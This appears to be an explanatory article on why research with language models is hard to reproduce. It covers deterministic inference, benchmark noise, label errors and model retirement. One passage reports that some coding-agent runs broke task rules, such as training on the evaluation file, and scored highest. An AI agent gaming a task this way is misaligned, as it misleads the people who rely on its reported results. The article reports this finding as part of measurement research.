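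FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' fix, LayerCast, keeps the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the GPU uses them. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32 and was nearly as consistent, with fewer than 3.4% of answers diverging. It still does all its arithmetic in FP32, so it presumably saves much less time than memory.

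### Deterministic modes and what they cost

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can now turn on batch-invariant kernels in vLLM and SGLang, another widely used open-source program. Neither program uses them by default. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta and works on certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option. With either option, a request with a fixed seed also gives the same text when sampling at temperatures above 0.

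*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports the SGLang developers' test of their deterministic mode with Qwen3-8B. They ran each of several prompts 50 times in changing batches. Most prompts gave between 2 and 18 different outputs in normal operation, but every prompt gave only one in deterministic mode.

This consistency makes the model slower. Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely, partly because they come from different models, versions and workloads. The table gives each one as the time needed compared with normal operation.

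| Test | Software and workload | Time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | vLLM with He's kernels, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers | 1.6 to 2.1 times (26 seconds became 42 to 55) |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | 1.3 times on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM, three large models including Qwen3-235B | Up to 3.8 times |

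The operator of a shared server might be reluctant to offer a mode for repeatable output because it can also slow down requests that don't need it. In a test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, but all of them had to go through slower kernels, and the server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Two newer designs avoid most of this slowdown by keeping the standard kernels. Most of these kernels treat every request in a batch of a given size the same way, so a request's result changes only if the batch size changes. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun keeps the size constant by processing each prompt alone and then filling the batch with dummy requests. In their tests, it produced 15% to 324% more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It works poorly when a server has few requests, because the GPU then spends most of its time on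 the dummies.

Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check. When Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42, it discarded 18% of the tokens from Qwen3-8B and 45% from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts. A tiny rounding difference might send a token to a different part, which would explain the higher figure.

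The existing modes also work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared logits from pairs of runs that should have been identical, varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. It also compared tokens the model had generated one at a time with the same tokens read in as a prompt. The table shows how many of the 784 pairs matched to the last bit. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

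| Software and mode | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, normal | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |
| Vosti | 784 | 784 |

Gemma, a family of open-weight models from Google, restricts attention in some layers to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether to apply this window, which also affects how it divides up the sums. One long request can therefore change the rounding for all the others. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so researchers should check that their model is on it.

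A mismatch in this test may leave the text unchanged, because most logits are too far apart for a difference in the last bit to matter. Nearly all of the mismatches for SGLang with Triton on Llama came from comparing generated tokens with tokens read in as a prompt. That difference would affect a repeated request only if the server had to recompute part of an answer, for example after clearing its cache. Qin and colleagues' program, Vosti, matched on every pair, and they proved, under stated assumptions, that its scheduling and caching cannot change the logits. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than normal operation, and it runs on only one GPU.

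No commercial API appears to offer its customers batch-invariant output. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five models through APIs at supposedly deterministic settings and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% across ten runs. The loss of speed from batch-invariant inference might not remain an obstacle. Cankaya reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and describes the slowdown as minimal. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek uses these kernels for debugging and to make training reproducible.

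### What deterministic inference does not fix

A deterministic mode guarantees identical output only for a fixed model on fixed hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the type of GPU, the version of the kernels, the number format and the number of GPUs that share the arithmetic. Any of these changes can alter the order of addition or how the chip rounds. A researcher who repeats a study on a newer GPU, with every setting the same, may therefore get different text.

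Cankaya found that changing the number format had the largest effect on the results, followed by changing the attention kernel, the type of GPU, and the batch size. Major updates to Nvidia's software changed the numbers inside the model by 1% to 5%, while a minor one had no effect. Outputs from two companies that host the same open-weight model in different number formats could therefore differ more than outputs from the same company at different times of day.

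In principle, researchers can reproduce an old GPU's results without the GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. It matched a complete pass through Qwen3-4B, a small model, bit for bit. A researcher would need to know the original hardware, software and batch size to use it, and running a whole study this way would probably be far too slow. The program could still show whether a disputed output came from the setup that a paper describes.

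Deterministic inference also cannot prevent differences caused by a change to the weights. If a provider replaces one snapshot with another, the new model may answer a request the same way every time and still answer it differently from the old model.

Deterministic inference also does not reveal a near-tie. If two labels have probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, a batch-invariant server will return the same one a thousand times, but a server with a different type of GPU might return the other label just as consistently.

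## How varying text changes measured results

Different wording changes a research result only if it changes what the researcher extracts from the text, such as a label, a score, or whether a program passes its tests. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs differed in text and how often they differed in test results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They ran LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another, in three number formats. On average, 48% of the programs differed between any two formats, but only 6% changed between passing and failing the tests.

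### Stable averages can hide changing answers

The same researchers ran a newer version of LLaDA ten times, with a different seed each time, on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, but any two runs gave different answers to about 12% of the questions. With only two options, every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and most of these changes cancelled out. Ten runs with the same seed gave identical answers.

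Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes from one wrong answer to another. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, changing a batch-size setting altered LLaDA's answers to 13% of the questions, but only 8% switched between right and wrong. Changes between wrong answers would matter in a study that sorts texts into fourteen policy frames, because a text in the wrong frame still adds to that frame's count.

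Fang, Jiang and colleagues tested mainly one family of diffusion models, and these percentages may not carry over to ordinary language models. The cancelling does. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test of coding agents in which one model, GLM-5.1, went through 32 test cases five times. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. (The overall score also includes graders' ratings, which varied less.)

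A researcher who reports only an average can tolerate individual labels that change between runs. But if the researcher publishes those labels or uses them as a variable in a later analysis, a colleague could not regenerate the dataset row by row.

### Which questions, and which answers

A benchmark score is uncertain because the benchmark contains only some of the possible questions and the model gave only some of its possible answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first source data noise and the second prediction noise. The total variance of a score is the sum of their variances.

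Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A researcher who repeats a study on its original questions only has to allow for prediction noise, but one who claims that a model is good at programming in general has to allow for data noise as well.

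Prediction noise has a simple formula. Suppose a model answers question *i* correctly with probability pᵢ. Its mark on that question is 1 or 0, and the variance of such a mark is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the answers are independent, the variances add up, and dividing the total mark by the number of questions *n* divides the variance by n²:

Var(score) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n²

Averaging R runs divides this variance by R. The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero for a question the model always or never gets right, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for one it gets right half the time.

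If a model always answers 50 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly, never answers 10 correctly, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, its average score is 70%. Only the 40 uncertain questions contribute to the score's variance, which is 40 × 0.25 / 100² = 0.001, so the standard deviation is 3.2 percentage points.

If two laboratories each run this benchmark once on the same model, the difference between their scores has twice the variance of a single score, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5 points. In 95% of cases the difference will be less than about 9 points (1.96 standard deviations). One laboratory could report 74% and the other 66% without either having made a mistake. If each averages ten runs, this limit falls to about 3 points.

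| Runs per laboratory | Standard deviation, same 100 questions | Difference between two laboratories by chance (95% limit) | Standard deviation, if the questions are also a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Any two runs in this example disagree on about 20 of the 100 questions. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions with the same mix, they would still disagree on 20%, but the standard deviation of the score would be only 0.7 points. A larger dataset therefore gives a more stable average score even though individual answers change just as often.

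The last column of the table applies to generalized accuracy. Its values level off at 3.3 points because repeating the same 100 questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions were chosen. A common mistake is to treat ten runs of 100 questions as 1,000 independent answers, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points. This would be correct for 1,000 different questions answered once each. It is too large for accuracy on the 100 fixed questions, where the correct value is 1.0, and much too small for accuracy on questions in general, where the correct value is 3.5.

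Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same double error in real data, by a factor of about two in each direction. They had 16 models attempt 99 recent LeetCode programming problems five times with each of two prompts, mostly at temperature 0.3. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. With so few uncertain problems, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. After allowing for both kinds of noise, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Repetition would be more useful at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

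Wang, by contrast, found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, so repetition helps a great deal. Zhou and colleagues' limit applies to the score of one model, whereas Wang analysed the difference between two models that answer the same questions. Similar models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so most of the data noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but the prediction noise remains. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, Wang calculates that a gap in overall scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

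The formula assumes that runs are independent. If a provider returns a stored answer or updates the model during the experiment, the spread between runs no longer measures prediction noise.

### Long tasks

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. The input for each step includes the agent's text and tool results from earlier steps, so a small early difference can change what the agent does and finds out in every later step.

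Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They ran three models, each inside two different agent programs, ten times at the temperature the model's developers recommend and ten times at 0, for 60,000 attempts in total. For a given model, agent program and temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, compared with the 1.4 that the formula gives for 500 tasks with the mix of certain and uncertain questions in the example above.

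Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. In one of the two agent programs, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the issues at temperature 0.6, and between 19.8% and 25.2% at temperature 0. The average for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for such tasks, fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point.

Runs of DeepSWE-preview typically diverged at the fifth token at its recommended temperature and at the 56th token at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B attempted to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. Their reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, after which one run planned to search for the relevant class and the other planned to check the source code. The first looked only in the file where it assumed the class would be, inserted its change in the wrong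 place and broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

Such reversals are common. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run of the other agent program. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for more than a third of the issues, one attempt does not show whether the agent can solve them.

The number of runs needed to tell two systems apart follows from the standard deviation between runs and the size of the difference:

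runs per system ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. In the 100-question example, a 3-point difference takes about 18. Ten runs would keep chance differences below 3 points, but a real 3-point difference would reach significance only slightly more than half the time.

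Many research teams care about one task of their own rather than the average over 500, so differences between runs don't average out across tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program by the probability that it ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one, using a million flights that the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times each. The highest and lowest average scores among the six pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between identical runs, 0.0107. If a team had compared two agent programs on the same model with three runs each, the weaker one would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the two agent programs apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113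 runs of each.

Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation. These included the seven highest-scoring runs in the study, so reporting the best of several runs to deal with noise would have favoured the invalid ones. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best run works if the runs are first checked for rule-breaking.

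The spread also varies widely across benchmarks. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports four or five repeated evaluations of one unchanged agent on each of five benchmarks, with standard deviations from 4.5 to 20.8. Four or five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but it still isn't safe to use one benchmark's error bar for another.

### From labels to conclusions

In social science, the model's answers are usually labels, and the result is a statistic computed from them. How wrong labels affect that statistic depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose 30% of one party's tweets and 25% of another's are hostile, and the model flips 5% of all labels at random. The measured rates become 32% and 27.5%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. Random errors like these mostly make real differences harder to find.

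Errors that affect one group more than another can create a difference where none exists. Suppose instead that 25% of both parties' tweets are hostile. The model labels one party's tweets perfectly but marks 5% of the other's harmless tweets as hostile. It labels about 98% of all tweets correctly, and it finds hostility rates of 25% and 28.75%. With 2,000 tweets from each party, that false difference is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.007).

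Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets and wrote hypotheses that a researcher might test with the labels, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human reference labels and on a model's labels. A model's conclusion counted as wrong if it found an effect that the reference labels did not show, missed one that they did, or found one in the opposite direction. Each task had five to seven plausible prompts. Every model ran at temperature 0, so the differences come almost entirely from the choice of model and prompt rather than sampling.

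| Labels from | Wrong conclusions | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

False effects are given as a share of the hypotheses for which the reference labels show no effect. Missed and reversed effects are given as a share of the hypotheses for which the reference labels do show an effect. The first column gives the two groups equal weight, and by this measure the smallest model was hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o found a real effect in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by 41% on average.

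The reference labels come from people, who also make mistakes, so the true rates could be higher or lower than these. Baumann and colleagues found that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for this uncertainty. Accurate labels did not reliably lead to correct conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses) still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

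Baumann and colleagues found that a researcher could usually get a desired result by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses without a real one, and at least one reversed the effect for 68% of those with a real one. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false effect for 70% of the hypotheses. Readers could not detect this selection from the published paper, since each combination looks reasonable on its own.

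Results can differ between models even when each model's labels are repeatable. *Benchmark Illusion* rescored the essay experiment with greedy decoding and vLLM's settings for reproducible output. On the science essays, the estimated effect of the teaching programme ranged from 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 with Gemma-3-27B. Even if each model returned the same figure on every rerun, the two figures would still differ by a factor of two. For this reason, *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) treats agreement between three runs of the same setup separately from agreement between different versions of the task.

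### What reduces wrong conclusions

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to prevent these errors. The simplest was to discard the model's labels and analyse only a random sample of human ones. With 100 human labels, this method found false effects about 10% of the time. Adding the model's labels for all the remaining texts raised that rate to 30–38%. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was about 20%, lower than for any model alone. Most of these errors were missed effects, because a small sample has little statistical power.

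Two statistical corrections keep the model's labels but adjust for their errors. In design-based supervised learning, people label a sample of texts chosen with known probabilities, and the method uses that sample to estimate the model's errors and correct the whole dataset. Confidence-driven inference works similarly but has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. With 100 human labels, it reduced the rate of false effects to the intended 5%. However, the rate of missed effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than without a correction.

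Baumann and colleagues therefore suggest using human labels alone, or confidence-driven inference, when a false discovery would be worse than a missed effect. When a missed effect would be worse, as in replication studies, they suggest mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels. This second suggestion is hard to accept, because a replication is meant to test whether an effect is real, and a method that finds false effects about a third of the time would confirm many that are not.

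Changing the prompt helped little. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the statistical model could explain, though that model explained only 15% of the total. Choosing the model that best matched the human labels, instead of always using GPT-4o, cut the rate of wrong conclusions by about 4 percentage points. In Liu's *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), taking the majority label across several wordings of a prompt made labels more reproducible, but a majority vote cannot remove an error that all the wordings share.

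To guard against deliberate selection, Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before the analysis and report the results from all of them. Human labels also help when someone repeats a study after the original model is no longer available, because that person can check the new model against the same labels and correct for its errors separately.

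## Model names, hidden components and retirement dates

Sampling and rounding make answers vary even when the model stays the same. To repeat a study, a researcher also needs access to the model used in it, which the paper often identifies only by name.

### What a model name refers to

A snapshot name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 includes a date and refers to a model that the provider promises not to change. An undated alias such as gpt-4o points to whichever snapshot the provider chooses. "ChatGPT" is a product that OpenAI changes regularly, and Michaelov and colleagues note that the company has not always announced the changes or made them for all users at once. A paper that says only "ChatGPT" therefore does not identify the model, and even adding the date of use may not be enough to identify it.

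The name "GPT-4" does not identify a single model. A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes eight snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, dated from March 2023 to April 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 are separate models. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

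The provider decides when an alias switches to a new model. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so the same script would have used different models in April and June. Google emails users two weeks before some of these switches. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, Google clarified in July 2026 that this applies to breaking changes, which could stop existing code from working. A new model that accepts the same requests but answers them differently would presumably not count as a breaking change.

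Readers also cannot assume that an alias pointed to the newest snapshot at the time. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in November 2024, but the alias gpt-4o still pointed to the August 2024 version in 2026. Gilardi and colleagues' paper gives the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, by April 2026 that alias pointed to a snapshot from January 2024, which did not exist when they labelled their tweets. OpenAI scheduled the alias and the snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026.

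Some recent models have no dated name. The forum list shows none for the GPT-5.6 models, and Anthropic's model names have had no date since Claude Opus 4.6. A model with an undated name may still never change, but a reader can't tell from the name whether it does.

### The parts around the model

Michaelov and colleagues list many components that can surround the language model in a chat product. The table gives the main ones, with examples of how each might affect a study that labels tweets.

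| Component | What it does | Possible effect on tweet labels |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model the provider's instructions before the user's first message | An instruction to stay neutral on politics could make the model less willing to call a tweet hostile |
| Routing | Chooses which of several models answers | Short tweets might go to a small model and long ones to a larger one |
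| Memory | Adds information from the user's earlier conversations | Labels for earlier tweets could influence later ones |
| Filters | Block or replace some requests and answers | Labels could be missing for the most abusive tweets |
| Web search | Adds text from websites | The model could find the published labels |
| Other tools | Let the model use a calculator or run code | Totals could come from a program, which makes the model look better at arithmetic |

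In a chat product with memory, even Gilardi and colleagues' precaution of a new session for each text might not be enough.

A researcher who measures a closed system cannot tell which part of its behaviour comes from the language model, which Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. Most providers do not publish the system prompts of their chat products, and Claude is one of the few for which any part is public. Researchers who use an API can write their own system prompt, but the provider may still add or update components without their knowledge.

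In 2025, changes to the system prompt drastically altered the replies of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation, and the company then began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that was active for 16 hours and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A researcher who sampled Grok's political statements on one of those days would have measured the altered instructions as much as the model.

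The surrounding software also affects test scores. Michaelov and colleagues cite work by Schick and colleagues (2023), in which a system that could call a calculator did better at arithmetic than the language model alone. Two papers could therefore correctly report different arithmetic scores for the same model because one tested it with a calculator and the other without. Users of a chat product often can't tell whether the model they tested had a calculator.

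Since GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a paper that names ChatGPT may not refer to a single model. Before then, users chose a model from a menu. *The invisible orchestrator* (Sampaio, 2025) describes the router that replaced this. It sends simple requests to a smaller, faster model and complex ones to a model that takes more computing time, and it also determines whether to search the web. OpenAI said at the launch that it would keep training the router on signals such as when users switched models, and that smaller versions would take over once a user reached a usage limit. The same question could therefore reach different models, even on the same day.

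The API did not use ChatGPT's router, but it offered several GPT-5 models, including gpt-5, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-pro. In a paper, "GPT-5" could refer to any of these or to the mixture of models in ChatGPT.

Researchers can also use a language model without choosing one. NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, the three most widely used programs for analysing interviews and other qualitative material, now include automatic summaries and coding that run on GPT models. Sampaio points out that two researchers with the same version of MAXQDA could get different results if the model behind it has changed. With a statistics program such as SPSS, a researcher can install the old version.

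Sampaio concludes that replication used to be difficult in practice and is now "impossible in principle". This is fair for getting the same text from ChatGPT, but it goes too far for the API, where a researcher can name a snapshot and use the same model until the provider retires it.

### The Codex withdrawal

A provider can withdraw a model quickly. Codex was an OpenAI model that wrote code, and researchers used it widely. On a Monday in March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in their abstracts. The count was rough, since some of these preprints may only have mentioned the model, and other papers that used it may not have named it in the abstract or may have appeared elsewhere.

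OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex for some purposes. AI Snake Oil objected mainly that a researcher who failed to reproduce a Codex result on a newer model would not know whether the failure came from the change of model or an error in the original paper. After the criticism, OpenAI said researchers could apply to keep using Codex, but it decided who qualified and offered access only "for a limited period of time".

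At that point, OpenAI promised to keep snapshots of its newer models for only three months, but it kept them much longer. The first GPT-4 snapshot, from March 2023, remained available until 26 March 2026, and the June 2023 snapshot was due to last until October 2026. OpenAI now also publishes minimum notice periods, which are far longer than three days for any generally available model unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement.

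OpenAI now uses the name "Codex" for its coding agent and for models such as gpt-5.3-codex, so the name can refer to quite different systems in a 2022 paper and a 2026 paper.

### How long models last

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants, such as those for coding or "deep research", and for image generation models. OpenAI may retire preview models, which have "preview" in their names, with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Researchers can look up a model's shutdown date through the API before they start a study.

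OpenAI has not always kept to its own minimum notice period. On 14 October 2026 it announced that two general models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on its deprecations page.

The table gives the lifetimes of some models widely used in research and of two recent Google models. Each lifetime runs from the date in the snapshot's name, or from the release date for Google models, to the day the provider stops serving the model.

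| Model | Start | End | Notice | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first snapshot) | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 6 months | 36 months |
| GPT-4o (August snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
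| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 6 months | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 1 month | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Same day | 2 months |

Each generation of OpenAI's general models in the table was available for less time than the one before. Anthropic's models have mostly lasted little more than a year, and Anthropic tells users that it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

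Research often takes longer than that. Schedules vary a great deal between fields, but suppose that a team starts to use a model three months after its release, spends six months on the study and the manuscript, and waits nine months for peer review and revision. The paper would appear 18 months after the model's release. If the team used GPT-5, it would publish two months after the model's shutdown. Claude Opus 4.1 would be retired three months into the review, so the team could not then run an extra test that a reviewer requested. The August version of GPT-4o would remain available for 11 months after publication, which would give other researchers some time to repeat the work.

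Preprints and fast conferences shorten the delay, so a colleague who acts quickly may still be able to use the model, but its retirement date limits later checks. For example, Baumann and colleagues' comparison of 18 models includes GPT-4o and open-weight models such as Llama-3.1-70B. After 14 January 2027, researchers will be able to regenerate the Llama labels but not the GPT-4o ones, unless OpenAI makes an exception.

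### Anthropic's and Google's policies

Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI but gives a clearer minimum lifetime. Its *Model deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of 60 days for publicly released models, and all five notices the company gave for such models in 2026 were 60 to 62 days long. In 2025 it gave about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. For each active model, Anthropic also publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire the model. The date for Claude Opus 4.7 is 16 April 2027, exactly one year after its release.

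These dates cover only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud have their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they offer, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available from another company. Researchers should check before giving up on a rerun.

A request to a retired Claude model fails with an error. Google used to do something similar. An older version of its *Gemini deprecations* defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off". But since October 2026, Google has redirected requests for several retired Gemini models to newer ones. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December 2026. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

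Redirection helps businesses keep their applications working, but for researchers it is worse than an error, because an old script can run successfully on a different model. A colleague who repeats a Gemini 2.5 Pro study and finds a different result might blame the original authors, even though the new answers came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some old scripts will still fail because the newer models reject certain settings that the older ones accepted.

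Google's advance statements about availability have offered limited protection. On 18 September 2026, it wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice to people who had already used them, but it deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later. Preview models can be retired sooner. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025, announced its shutdown on 26 February 2026 and shut it down 11 days later. The old name then pointed to the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

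Hosts retire open-weight models too. In July 2026, Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop serving 16 open models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anyone can still download those weights and run them, or find another host.

### Retired features

A provider can also withdraw a feature that a study depended on while the model remains available. OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning, which lets researchers train a model further on their own examples. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to create a new fine-tuned model this way. A newcomer therefore can't repeat a fine-tuning study from its training data, even if the base model is still running. Existing fine-tuned models shut down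 together with their base models.

OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts feature to end on 30 November 2026. The feature lets users save a prompt on OpenAI's servers and refer to it by an identifier, so a researcher who published only the identifier would leave readers without the prompt.

Anthropic's newer models already rejected custom values of temperature, top-p and top-k, and the API version dated 21 October 2026 removed these settings for every model. Repeating a temperature-0 study on an older Claude model therefore also requires an earlier API version.

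### Why providers retire models

Providers mostly cite the cost of keeping old models running. Anthropic said in its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost and complexity of offering models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Google limited access to the Gemini 2.5 models, citing capacity. The argument is plausible because each model needs its own GPU memory. An old model with few users also can't fill large batches, so its GPUs would be idle much of the time.

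OpenAI gives somewhat different reasons for retiring models. When it announced many retirements in April 2026, it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. For an earlier group, it cited declining use. Several users in the *Deprecation notice* thread objected that losing a model they depended on made their work less reliable. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI can maintain fewer models more easily, but each retirement disrupts the people who used that model.

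Cost is a weaker argument against occasional access. Researchers repeating a study can usually wait days for answers, so a provider could briefly load a retired model, process all the waiting requests together and remove it. No provider seems to offer this as a standard service. Michaelov and colleagues say that closed models would support reliable evaluation better if providers let users specify an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period and gave trustworthy assurances about both. As of March 2026, they knew of no provider that did so.

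### Access after retirement

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models ends researchers' access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and says it hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. Preserving the weights makes a later rerun possible, but outside researchers cannot do one until Anthropic runs the model for them.

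So far, Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app, and researchers can request API access. Anthropic says it intends to grant these requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users were attached to the model's character, and it has not promised to do the same for other models.

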